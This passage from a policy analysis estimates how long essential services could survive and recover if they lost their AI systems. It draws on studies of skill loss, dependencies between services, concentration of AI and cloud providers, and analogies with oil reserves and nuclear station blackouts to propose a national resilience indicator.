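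Even when an organisation still employs enough people, they may have become worse at the work. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. After the AI arrived, doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The study, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

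Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the central estimate, doctors working without AI would miss growths in 60 more patients per thousand. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners who had never learned to work without AI can't explain the drop.

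The study was observational, though, and other things also changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The detection rate with AI, about 25%, was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. If AI helped at all, either something else made detection harder or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Loss of skill could explain the lower rate if it also affected examinations with AI, but so could the heavier workload.

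The most important question for estimating recovery time is how quickly the doctors would improve if they lost the AI permanently. The study couldn't measure this because the doctors still had access to the AI. If they had only become less attentive, they might recover within days of knowing that the AI was no longer checking the screen. If they had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like, recovery would take longer.

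Aviation has a longer history of automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hands-on control and instrument scanning had mostly held up, even when they seldom practised. They did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, and the study did not compare the pilots with their own earlier performance. Still, the findings are a reason to be careful with drills that test only whether people can still carry out the steps.

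When people stop practising altogether, they lose more. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined earlier experiments and found that performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person would then do worse than about 92% of people had done when the training ended. A claims clerk who hasn't decided a case for two years may have lost about that much skill, but a doctor who still does half the examinations without AI has lost much less.

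Newcomers who learn a job with AI may never learn to do it without AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave Turkish secondary-school students a chatbot based on GPT-4 for mathematics practice. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that neither group could use AI for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. School mathematics is very different from medicine, but the result suggests that a staff list can overstate how many people could do the work without AI.

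### Training new people

If too few people can do the work, an organisation has to train more. For licensed occupations, official rules set a minimum:

| Occupation | Official requirement |
|---|---|
| Radiologist, United Kingdom | medical school, two foundation years, then five years of specialty training |
| Solicitor, England and Wales | two years of qualifying work experience, as well as exams |
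| Airline pilot, United States | normally 1,500 hours of flying, with lower limits for military pilots and some graduates |

Someone who flew 20 hours a week would need 75 weeks to reach 1,500 hours. If a hospital lost the AI that read its scans and had too few radiologists to take over, a student who started specialty training that day would be ready five years later. For such jobs, a plan to recover by training new people is of little use unless the service can survive for years without the AI.

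Rules can be relaxed in an emergency, and a person doesn't always need the full licence to take over the part of the job that the AI did. People who once held the qualification can also return much faster than beginners can train. American pilots who want to fly by instruments alone must have practised certain procedures within the past six months. Pilots who have been out of date for more than six months must pass a proficiency check, but they don't have to repeat their training. A planner should therefore count separately the people who do the work now, those who used to do it, and those who would have to learn it from the beginning.

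The number of teachers also limits how quickly offices can recover. Suppose every benefits office in a country loses its AI, and together they need 10,000 more caseworkers. If 200 people can teach the job and each can take a class of ten, each 20-day round of classes trains 2,000 caseworkers. Training all 10,000 takes five rounds, or 100 days. An office that estimated its own recovery time at 44 days probably assumed a teacher would be available on the first day.

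### Why planned times are usually too short

Ford's suppliers gave optimistic recovery times because they wanted to please a customer, but people also underestimate how long their own work will take when they have no one to please. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they still predicted only 49 days.

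Plans also tend to leave out whole stages. A technician may be right that a model takes an hour to install, but that estimate leaves out the time other people need to find every system that uses the old model and to approve the new one.

Adding up typical times for each system causes a further error when the service needs all of them. Suppose a hospital has to move ten systems to a new model, and each has a 90% chance of being ready within 30 days. If the delays are unrelated, the chance that all ten are ready is

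0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

The plan for each system is sound, but the hospital will probably miss its date. In practice, the same approval office may be holding up several systems at once, which makes it more likely that they all finish on time and also more likely that they are all late.

### Timing a switchover

An organisation can find out how long a switchover takes by doing one. The benefits office could declare its usual model unavailable for a tenth of its cases and give those cases to another company's model. It would record when somebody noticed the outage, when a manager decided to switch, when the new model was connected, when legal and security staff approved it, and when work returned to normal speed and accuracy. Until then, staff would handle those cases by hand.

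Suppose the stages take 4, 2, 14 and 4 days from the start of the decision, instead of the 2, 1, 9 and 3 in the plan. The total is 24 days instead of 15, so the plan was too short by a factor of 1.6:

margin = 10 − 24 = −14 days

The office might also multiply the 44 days for the human route by 1.6, which gives about 70 days. This correction is rough, because training may go wrong for different reasons than a software approval does, but it is still likely to be more accurate than the untested estimate. After several drills, the office can plan around one of the slower times instead of the average.

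A drill leaves out some of the delays of a real emergency. The old provider is still there to answer questions, the new one isn't dealing with a rush of other customers, and staff who know the date in advance will have a decision ready. The measured time is therefore more likely to be too short than too long, although people might cut corners in a real emergency that they wouldn't cut in a drill.

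Drills also shorten the recovery. Once the office has approved the second model, it can keep that approval current, so the next switchover doesn't need those 14 days. Recovery then takes 10 days, the same as the time-to-survive. If agreeing beforehand on who may order the switch also cuts the decision from four days to one, the office recovers in seven days and has a three-day margin. It has to test the second model again whenever either model changes, which could be every few months.

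A second model doesn't help if the office loses every model at once. To test the 44-day estimate, the office would also have to rehearse the training, perhaps by hiring ten people and timing how long each takes to learn to handle a full day's cases without AI.

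## How links between services change the two times

In the calculations so far, only the benefits office loses its AI. It still has electricity, and banks still pay its claimants. If the power company and the banks also lost their AI on the same day, the office might have to close long before its backlog reached the limit, and it couldn't fully reopen until they had recovered.

### Why averages mislead

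Suppose a town loses all its AI at once. If the other services kept running, the hospital would last 30 days, the water company 20, card payments 10 and the electricity supply 4. The average is 16 days, but the town has no electricity after day 4, and the other services soon stop too.

| Service | Time-to-survive if the others keep working | What stops it | Time-to-survive in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
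| Electricity | 4 days | the loss of its own AI | 4 days |
| Water | 20 days | its generators run out of fuel a day after the power fails | 5 days |
| Card payments | 10 days | the batteries run out two days after the power fails | 6 days |
| Hospital | 30 days | it can manage for only a day without mains water | 6 days |

The hospital has enough generator fuel to reach day 7, but the taps run dry on day 5. In general, a service's time-to-survive is the smallest of these numbers:

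- how long it could last without its own AI
- for each essential input, how long that input lasts plus how long the service can manage without it

A hospital that used no AI would still close on day 6. An organisation can therefore depend on AI without using any, and a register that lists only the AI it uses will not include that dependence.

The town can't use the hospital's spare days to keep the power station running. Doubling the hospital's 30 days to 60 would not keep it open any longer, but six more days of electricity would keep it open until day 12. Averaging margins is misleading for the same reason, because it lets one sector's spare days offset another's shortfall. Two sectors with margins of +30 and −10 days average +10, even if the second supplies the first with power.

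An input is essential only if the service would fall below its minimum level without it. The hospital could probably treat patients for months without card payments, so card payments don't limit its time-to-survive.

### Waiting for another service to recover

Recovery times also depend on other services. A simple rule is:

time-to-recover = the service's own repair time + the longest time-to-recover among the services its repair needs

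Suppose card payments fail and the repair takes 3 days. The engineers can't start without support from a software firm, which has also stopped working and needs 5 days to recover. Payments return after 5 + 3 = 8 days. A pharmacy chain that can last 4 days without card payments would calculate a margin of 4 − 3 = +1 day if it counted only the repair, but its real margin is 4 − 8 = −4 days.

If the repair also needed the telephone network, which returns after 2 days, the total would still be 8 days because the engineers wait for both at the same time. Long chains delay recovery more because the waits add up. If the software firm couldn't begin its own 5 days of work until electricity returned on day 4, the firm would recover on day 9 and payments on day 12.

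The rule overestimates recovery time when part of a repair can start early. If only the last day of work on the payment system needs the software firm, the engineers can do the rest while they wait, and payments return after 6 days.

Some repairs depend on AI tools, such as the coding tool that developers lost when the Pentagon removed Claude. An estimate of repair time therefore has to assume the same loss of AI as the rest of the analysis. If the software firm needs 5 days to recover with a coding agent and 15 without one, then after the loss of all AI it recovers in 15 days, and payments recover in 18.

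### Repairs that need each other

Now suppose the software firm rents its computers and can't switch them back on until its card payment goes through. Write P for the recovery time of payments and S for that of the software firm:

P = 3 + S

S = 5 + P

Together these give P = 8 + P, which has no solution because each repair has to wait for the other. The recovery plan therefore has no possible first step, and people would have to invent one during the emergency, probably by accepting a cheque.

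An AI company could create such a loop if its engineers relied on its own model to diagnose and repair the systems that run the model.

Power grid operators have long had to deal with this problem. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid. After a total blackout, the grid can't supply that electricity until some stations are running again. Operators therefore arrange for some stations to start without power from the grid, which engineers call a black start. A hydroelectric station can do this with a battery or a small diesel generator. It then sends power along a line to a larger station, which starts up and helps to start others. The operators reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand doesn't overwhelm the few stations that are running.

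A loop breaks if one service in it can restart unaided, but the recovery times depend on which one. If the payments company kept engineers who could do the whole repair alone in 12 days, payments would return on day 12 and the software firm on day 17. If the software firm could instead restart unaided in 7 days, it would return on day 7 and payments on day 10, both sooner than in the first case.

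A service that uses AI might start unaided if an engineer can still repair its code by hand, following instructions on paper. It might also start with an open-weight model on the firm's own machines, unless people had switched off all AI.

### How partial losses spread

The services in the town either worked or stopped. More often, a sector loses part of its output and other sectors lose part of theirs as a result. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes a model for this that Haimes and Jiang published in 2001. They adapted it from the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who studied how much each industry buys from the others. The equation is:

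q = Aq + c

Here q lists each sector's inoperability, the share of its normal output that it fails to deliver, and c lists the losses that the event causes directly. A is a table of the links between sectors. An entry of 0.4 means that the complete failure of one sector would reduce the other's output by 40%.

Take banks as sector 1 and telephone companies as sector 2. The event directly costs the banks 10% of their output and the telephone companies 30%:

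q₁ = 0.4q₂ + 0.1

q₂ = 0.2q₁ + 0.3

Putting the second equation into the first gives q₁ = 0.08q₁ + 0.22, so q₁ = 0.22 ÷ 0.92 = 0.239 and q₂ = 0.348. The banks lose about 24% and the telephone companies about 35%. If the telephone companies' minimum service level is 70% of normal output, they would just meet it after the direct loss alone, but the knock-on effects push them below it.

*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) sets out a version that works in rounds. Each round uses the losses from the round before:

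| Round | Banks | Telephone companies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct losses | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 22% | 32% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 23.8% | 34.6% |
| Final | 23.9% | 34.8% |

The two sectors depend on each other, just as the payments company and the software firm did, but this loop has a solution. Each pass around it multiplies the extra loss by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the additions soon become negligible.

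The model has no stocks, batteries or repair times, so its rounds don't correspond to days or any other fixed length of time. The banks' 24% loss could arrive within hours or after a month. The model therefore can't give either a time-to-survive or a time-to-recover. Later versions add a speed of recovery for each sector, which somebody has to estimate.

The model also leaves out substitution. The 0.4 stays the same even if the banks have satellite phones or their customers can walk into a branch. Real production can also be non-linear, as *A framework for modeling interdependencies among households, businesses, and infrastructure systems* (2020) notes. A hospital with generators may lose half its mains power without losing any output. Computable general equilibrium models, which economists use to represent a whole economy, can include substitution and non-linear effects, but they are more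 complicated.

The numbers in A are as doubtful as the equation. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), a paper on power cuts, takes them from national economic tables. In its formula, the entry linking banks to AI companies is the share of the banks' output that AI companies buy. If that share is 1% and every AI company shuts down, the formula gives the banks a 1% loss of output because they have lost those customers. It leaves out the effect of the fraud checks that the banks can no longer run.

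A study of dependence on AI needs to trace how a supplier's failure causes its customers to fail. The amount a customer spends on a supplier would be a poor guide to this effect, as Ford found with its cheap sensors. Drills and expert estimates would probably give better numbers.

*An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) reports a different objection from Dietzenbacher and Miller, who showed that the inoperability model gives the same result as Leontief's ordinary model with each loss divided by the sector's normal output. Expressing losses as percentages is convenient, but it adds no information about how sectors depend on each other. The model is still useful for finding the links that could do the most damage, where analysts should estimate the two times first.

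### Which networks are fragile

In 2012, an explosion at an Evonik chemical plant in Germany stopped production of an ingredient of nylon 12, a resin used in fuel and brake lines. Car makers and their suppliers warned that car production could stop within weeks. Even a car maker with several brake-line suppliers could have run short, because they all needed the same resin.

*Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains* (Papachristou, Rahimian and Azadegan, 2023) uses this case to introduce a measure of how well a whole network withstands failures. The measure is the highest failure rate of individual suppliers at which nearly all products remain available. In the model, a product can be made only if all its inputs are available and at least one of its own suppliers is working.

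Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. A product with three suppliers then has a 0.1³, or one in a thousand, chance of losing all of them. But if a finished product needs 50 inputs, each with three suppliers, the chance that at least one input is missing is about 5%. Papachristou and colleagues accordingly find that networks with very many raw materials tend to be fragile, while those with few raw materials, few finished goods and a limited number of links per product are more resilient.

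They also connect their measure to the risk exposure index that Simchi-Levi and colleagues used at Ford. They redefine exposure as the number of extra product failures to expect from a small shock to one product. The most exposed product is then the one with the highest score on this formula:

score = 1 + y × (sum of the scores of the products that use it)

Here y is the chance that a failure passes along a link. If y is 0.2 and three products use a component, but nothing uses those products, the component scores 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6. If each of the three products has three users of its own, the component's score rises to 1.96. Components far up the chain tend to score highest, even when they have few direct users.

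Papachristou and colleagues tested the connection on 34 maps of real supply chains. The networks that could withstand higher failure rates also had lower exposure, but both numbers come from simulated failures in the same model, which weakens the support. The formula also requires y to be small enough that each failure causes, on average, less than one further failure, so it doesn't cover the networks where failures would spread most easily. It also doesn't include how long a failure lasts, which the Ford method does.

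The results on suppliers that fail together are more directly relevant to AI. If the three suppliers in the example always fail at the same time, the chance of losing all three rises from 0.1% to 10%, the same as with a single supplier. In simulations of three small networks with ten suppliers per product, resilience fell steadily as failures became more correlated.

### Many firms, few providers

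A bank might buy its fraud checks from one company and its customer-service assistant from another, and later discover that both run on the same AI model in the same cloud. Even a bank that knows its own suppliers can't see how many other banks rely on them. Shelby argues that a single firm can't see or remove this shared dependence on its own.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, each firm uses one AI provider, and each provider has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. Each firm therefore has a 10% chance of losing its AI that year, however many other firms share its provider. If the firms are spread evenly across ten providers that fail independently, an average of ten firms a year lose their AI, and the chance of all 100 losing it in the same year is one in ten billion. If they all use one provider, the average is still ten firms a year, but there is a 10% chance that all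 100 lose their AI together.

A large provider might be more reliable than ten small ones. If its chance of failure were only 2%, the average firm would be safer using it, but society would have to weigh fewer failures against the possibility of a much worse one.

In the latest survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside companies had implemented 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only about 7% of all AI systems had that rating, compared with 16% two years earlier, but the number of such systems had grown. About a quarter of firms said they had deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for their own systems.

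The 53% figure doesn't show how many suppliers there are, but the cloud figures measure concentration more directly. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* puts the top three cloud providers' share of financial firms' AI infrastructure at 73%. Cloud concentration also predates the current AI boom. According to Claims Journal, a Bank of England survey published in 2020 found that roughly 70% of banks and 80% of insurers that used the cloud for infrastructure relied on two providers.

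Regulators outside Britain have similar concerns. Altiorem's summary, *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, says the Financial Stability Board's 2024 report on AI counted dependence on outside providers among the main risks. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reported that a European Central Bank paper from November 2026 found institutions could share a risk even when they used the same technology for different tasks. The paper added that banks could also be exposed through other companies that rely on AI. For example, a bank with an excellent fallback could still lose money if the firms it lends to had none.

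The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, concluded in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that posed a systemic risk. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that developments in advanced AI were connecting firms more closely through common technologies and providers. Both statements can be true, since the first was about the level of risk and the second was mainly about its direction.

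The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the view of members, practitioners who advise the Bank, that an outage at a provider could affect other firms within minutes. Errors that many firms share could spread gradually, and might become visible only when somebody compared the firms. Each firm's own monitoring might miss this silent degradation across the sector. The members also informally surveyed their professional contacts and found few alternatives for models and computing power, but the minutes give no figures.

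On 13 July 2026, British regulators began directly overseeing some of the shared suppliers as "critical third parties", namely the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The regulators can set resilience standards for these companies and require them to test scenarios and report serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026). Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose chatbots both failed on the same day in September 2026.

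### When everyone needs the same backup

After its drills, the benefits office could switch to a second AI provider in seven days, three days before its backlog reached the limit. But suppose 50 such offices all use provider A and have all chosen provider B as their fallback. B has spare capacity for 10,000 cases a day.

In a drill, one office asks B to handle 1,000 cases a day and B does so easily. When A really fails, all 50 ask at once, and B can give each of them only 200. By day 7, each office has a backlog of 4,200 cases. Its staff handle 400 cases a day and B handles another 200, so the backlog keeps growing by 400 a day. It reaches 6,000 after

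(6,000 − 4,200) ÷ 400 = 4.5 days

All 50 offices fail halfway through day 12. Each had a margin of +3 days on paper.

Sharing B's capacity equally may be the worst way to use it. Each office needs B to handle 600 of its cases a day to stop its backlog from growing, so B could keep 16 offices going indefinitely if it turned the other 34 away. Those 34 would fail on day 10, only a day and a half earlier than under equal shares. Someone would have to choose the 16, which would be easier to do fairly before the emergency.

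U.S. hospitals faced a shortage of this kind in 2017, when Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico. Papachristou and colleagues recount that Baxter, the largest supplier of saline bags to American hospitals, had three major plants there. Mainland hospitals had to ration bags and use other methods, such as giving fluids by mouth, until supplies recovered.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* from October 2025 list capacity constraints among the main risks of AI in finance. No one appears to have published an estimate of how much spare capacity AI providers would have if a large competitor failed. Providers could free some capacity by restricting less urgent customers or offering smaller models, but building new data centres would take far too long to help the benefits offices.

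People can be a shared backup too. If 50 offices all plan to hire from the same agency, each may be counting on the same 500 temporary staff. The recovery rule also ignores queues for repair teams. Suppose the software firm returns on day 5 and has one team, which needs three days for each customer's system. The first customer recovers on day 8, the second on day 11 and the third on day 14.

An office can protect itself by paying B to reserve capacity, which an ordinary account does not guarantee, but it has to pay even in years when nothing goes wrong. Someone also has to add up the reservations, because B could sell the same spare capacity to several customers, believing they will never need it at the same time. A regulator could ask every firm to name its fallback provider, then compare the total demand on each provider with what it could supply. For B, that demand is at least 30,000 cases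 a day, three times its spare capacity.

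## Tracking the margin over time

A benefits office that has reserved enough backup capacity this year may not have enough next year, because its caseload may double, its most experienced staff may retire, or a new model may replace the one it tested. To find out whether society's margin is shrinking, somebody would have to repeat the calculation for many services, using the same method each time. No one appears to do this for AI, but governments have tracked a similar figure for oil since the 1970s, and American regulators have set survival times for nuclear power stations since 1988.

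### Ninety days of oil

The oil crisis of 1973–74 quadrupled the price of a barrel, from $2.90 to $11.65, as Gervais (2025), in *Energy security data and indicators at the IEA*, recounts. Industrial countries then founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which are imports minus exports. The agency works out the figure like this:

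days of cover = emergency reserves ÷ average daily net imports in the previous calendar year

Suppose a country has 10 million barrels of oil in its tanks and imported 100,000 a day last year. The IEA deducts 10% for unreachable oil, such as the dregs at the bottom of a tank. Leaving aside some smaller adjustments, the country has 9 million barrels, enough to replace 90 days of imports. If its imports rise to 150,000 barrels a day, the same stock covers only 60 days.

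Something like this happened to Australia. It exported more oil than it imported when it joined the IEA in 1979, so it didn't have to hold any stocks. Then its oil production declined, some of its refineries closed, and its stocks fell below 90 days in 2012. They stood at 55 days in January 2020 (Laidlaw, *Liquid fuel security*, 2020) and 50 at the end of 2025 (Argus Media, *Australia’s oil refineries supplied until May*, 2026).

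Import cover can be longer than the time until fuel runs out, though the two are easy to confuse. A month after Australia reported 55 days of import cover, it had enough petrol for 25 days of normal use and enough diesel for 20, assuming no further imports or refining.

IEA members have released oil stocks together six times: in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in March 2026, after war in the Middle East had choked off exports through the Strait of Hormuz (IEA, *Oil security and emergency response*). In 2026 they pledged a record 400 million barrels, of which they had released about 330 million by mid-October (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026). *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their remaining emergency stocks at roughly 1.1 billion barrels. Japan had enough oil for 254 days of consumption at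 the start of the year, according to *Japan Set for Record Oil Reserve Release* (2026), and for 205 days by 9 May, according to S&P Global.

World supply exceeded demand again only in the autumn, about seven months after the war began (Xinhua, *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4*, 2026). That is much longer than 90 days, but the reserves didn't run out. The strait normally carries around a fifth of the world's oil and gas exports, as SBS noted, so most oil could still reach its buyers. If a country loses a fifth of its imports, a 90-day reserve lasts 90 ÷ 0.2 = 450 days. People also used less oil, partly because it was expensive.

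The drop in consumption will probably make oil stocks look larger in the 2027 statistics. Countries that imported less in 2026 will divide their stocks by a smaller number, so the same barrels will count for more days. An indicator based on the previous year's demand can therefore improve because a shortage forced people to consume less.

### Hours without power at a nuclear plant

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. The cooling systems normally run on grid electricity, with diesel generators as a backup. If both fail, the plant is in a "station blackout". Operators can then run the instruments and valves on batteries and drive some pumps with the reactor's own steam.

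Since 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required each plant to show that it can cope with a station blackout for a set time. The time depends on the number and reliability of the plant's generators, how often the local grid fails, and how long engineers would probably need to restore power. Under the Commission's guidance, plants had to last between 2 and 16 hours, and most had to last 4 or 8. The Commission in effect set a minimum time-to-survive from an estimate of the time-to-recover.

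Engineers can calculate how long a battery will last and check the answer by timing how long it takes to discharge. A battery that stores 1,600 amp-hours and supplies 200 amps runs for 8 hours, or about 16 if operators switch off half the equipment.

The batteries at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan could last about eight hours. Under Japanese guidelines from 1990, designers didn't have to plan for a long loss of power, because they could expect somebody to repair the power lines or generators. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded almost all of its generators. Workers needed about nine days to bring grid power back to the first of the damaged reactors. The margin was therefore roughly

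8 hours − 9 days = −8.7 days

Three reactor cores melted. The eight-hour figure for battery life also proved wrong. Water ruined the batteries of two of those reactors within the first hour or so, while the third reactor's batteries lasted more than a day because operators switched off whatever they could spare.

The US Commission responded in 2012 by ordering American plants to prepare for a blackout of any length. In a blackout, plants now use their installed equipment first, then portable pumps and generators, and then equipment from outside. The industry set up two national depots that can deliver equipment to any plant within 24 hours. These changes made the plants less dependent on guesses about when the grid would return.

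### What made these numbers measurable

Barrels and amp-hours are physical quantities that their owners can count. The rules also specify what the country or plant has lost (all its net imports, or all its outside and generator power) and how quickly it will use up what remains. Two inspectors who followed the same rules would therefore get nearly the same answer.

If an office that relies on AI loses it, the office has its staff's skills to fall back on rather than a stock of supplies. Managers can measure those skills in a drill without AI, much as they can discharge a battery to see how long it lasts.

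Even with oil, counting barrels also leaves things out, such as whether the pumps would work in an emergency. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reported that a federal watchdog warned in October 2026 that the American reserve was ageing and had no target size.

The larger omission is the recovery time. The IEA's 90 days is a time-to-survive with no time-to-recover to subtract from it, and Fukushima's designers assumed a short recovery. An AI indicator should report both time-to-survive and time-to-recover.

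### Designing the indicator

Each measurement covers one service at one organisation, such as emergency calls in one city or card payments at one bank. A national statistics office could list these services for electricity, water, telephones, health care, payments, benefits and food supply, and choose 200. It should include every service that has no substitute, such as the national grid, and draw the rest at random. The sample should also include organisations that use no AI, because they may close when a supplier loses its AI.

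Operators should report the inputs and let their regulator calculate the margin. In the same way, IEA members fill in a monthly questionnaire about their oil, and the agency uses the answers to check whether each holds the required 90 days of stocks. An operator that has to report only how many cases it finished without AI has less room to manipulate the figures than one that reports its own margin.

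| Information | Who provides it | How often | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily demand and current queue | Operator | Every quarter | Inspect the operator's records |
| Work that staff can do without AI | Operator | Every year, and after any large staff cut | Switch off the AI for part of the staff |
| Time to install another model | Operator | Every year, and after a change of model | Time a real switchover |
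| Time to train people | Operator | Every year | Time a small group of trainees |
| Spare capacity for new customers | AI providers | Every quarter | Compare it with what customers have reserved |
| Minimum service level | Regulator | Every few years | Publish results at the old and new levels |

Quarterly reports would be slow for AI, where a new model can arrive every few months, but official statistics are seldom faster. Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks slightly down; commercial stocks up in July 2026* (2026) appeared on 12 November, more than three months after July ended. PCAST, the US president's science advisers, suggested labelling every resilience measure with the date of its last assessment. For the AI indicator, this would show if a staff capacity figure given "as of this quarter" came from a drill three years ago.

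PCAST also proposed stress tests in which operators run physical infrastructure by hand for at least 24 hours. A day without AI would quickly expose a payment system with no fallback. But the benefits office would pass easily, because one day would add only a tenth of the backlog it can tolerate. The inspector should therefore also record how much work the office's staff finish during the test.

The regulator can't test all 200 services every year, but it could test 20 chosen at random, with little notice. Suppose those 20 reported that their staff could do 50% of the normal work without AI, but drills showed they could do only 40%. The reported capacity would be a quarter too high, so the regulator could multiply the other services' figures by 0.8. The benefits office's 400 cases a day would become 320, and its time-to-survive would fall from 10 days to 8.8 (6,000 ÷ 680).

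Rationing plans should also be on file, just as IEA members must keep measures ready that could cut oil use by up to 10%. If the benefits office could turn away a tenth of its applications in an emergency, its time-to-survive would rise to 6,000 ÷ 500 = 12 days. The regulator should publish the figures with and without rationing.

### Publishing a share instead of a mean

The main published figure should be the percentage of essential services with a negative margin, rather than the mean margin. In a mean, one service's spare days can hide another's shortfall, as the previous section showed. The mean also becomes infinite if even one service could carry on without AI forever.

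Capping the margins could get around this, but the mean would then depend on the cap. If nine of ten services have a margin of −5 days and the tenth can carry on indefinitely, the mean is +5.5 days with a cap of 100 days and −1.5 days with a cap of 30. The share of services with a negative margin is 90% in both cases.

A share is also easier to publish with honest uncertainty. For each service, the regulator can calculate the margin twice, using the most and the least favourable plausible figures. Suppose the results for 200 services are:

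- 60 have a negative margin even on the most favourable figures
- 90 have a positive margin even on the least favourable figures
- 50 could be either

The share is then between 30% and 55%. Assuming a simple random sample, sampling error extends this range by six or seven percentage points at each end, to about 24% to 62%. The range is wide, but the data don't support a more precise figure. More drills would reduce the number of unclear cases, and a larger sample would reduce the sampling error.

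Changes are easier to detect if the regulator follows the same services from year to year. Suppose the share with a negative margin rises from 30% to 35%. If the regulator drew a new sample of 200 each year, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance. If it kept the same 200, it might find that 14 services had gone from positive to negative and only 4 from negative to positive. If services were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The regulator would still need to add a few new services each year to keep the sample representative of those currently in use.

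A simple share counts a village clinic the same as a national payment system. The regulator could also publish a version that weights each service by the number of people who rely on it. In both versions, the margins should account for the links between services.

### The benefits office some years later

Several years later, the benefits office in the example receives 2,000 cases a day, and its remaining staff could handle only 200 of them without AI. It can still tolerate a backlog of 6,000. Practice has cut the time it needs to install another model from 15 days to 5.

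The time-to-survive has fallen from 10 days to

6,000 ÷ (2,000 − 200) = 3.3 days

If the office loses every model, it needs people to handle another 1,800 cases a day. As before, training takes 20 days and daily capacity then grows by 25 cases each day, so full capacity returns after 20 + 1,800 ÷ 25 = 92 days.

| | Originally | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases a day that staff can handle without AI | 400 | 200 |
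| Time-to-survive | 10 days | 3.3 days |
| Time to install another model | 15 days | 5 days |
| Time to replace AI with people | 44 days | 92 days |
| Margin after losing one provider | −5 days | −1.7 days |
| Margin after losing all models | −34 days | −89 days |

The office now copes better with the loss of one provider but much worse with the loss of every model. If it lost them all, the backlog would reach about 101,000 cases, and people would wait 50 days for a decision instead of 19. An indicator that covered only provider outages would show steady progress. Averaging the two margins would be little better, because the result (−45 days, down from −19.5) describes neither situation. The regulator therefore has to publish a separate series for each loss scenario.

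This pattern could easily become common. Ordinary outages give organisations regular practice at changing models and a good reason to get faster at it, but they get no regular practice at working without any AI.

The office's results also show a limitation of tracking only the share of services with a negative margin. All four of the office's margins are negative, so they would not change that share. A regulator could also publish the shares of services with margins worse than −30 days and worse than −60 days. The office would then appear in the −60 group for the first time.

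Most of the fall in time-to-survive comes from growth in demand. The office would last 3.75 days if the caseload had doubled and staff capacity had stayed the same, but 7.5 days if capacity had halved and the caseload had stayed the same. A survey of only lost jobs and skills would miss the larger cause.

Keeping the backlog limit at 6,000 as the caseload doubles holds the office to a stricter standard. The limit meant that nobody waited more than six days at 1,000 cases a day, but at 2,000 a day it means that nobody waits more than three. If the office kept the six-day maximum wait instead, it could tolerate a backlog of 12,000 cases and would last 6.7 days. Its margin after losing one provider would then be +1.7 days instead of −1.7, although its margin after losing all models would still be −85. Regulators should define the minimum service level by its effect on the public, such as the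 longest wait, and keep that constant.

### What existing measures cover

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, a set of country-level indicators by Gandhi and colleagues, is probably the closest thing to a national measure of resilience to AI risks. It groups the indicators into vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (what a country can do right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies that reduce the danger).

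When Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia, using public data, they didn't attempt an overall score. Their biggest practical problem was the lack of a baseline. Without an ideal level of resilience or comparable scores from other countries, they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, and a country can climb a ranking while getting weaker if the others weaken faster. They also had trouble finding up-to-date information.

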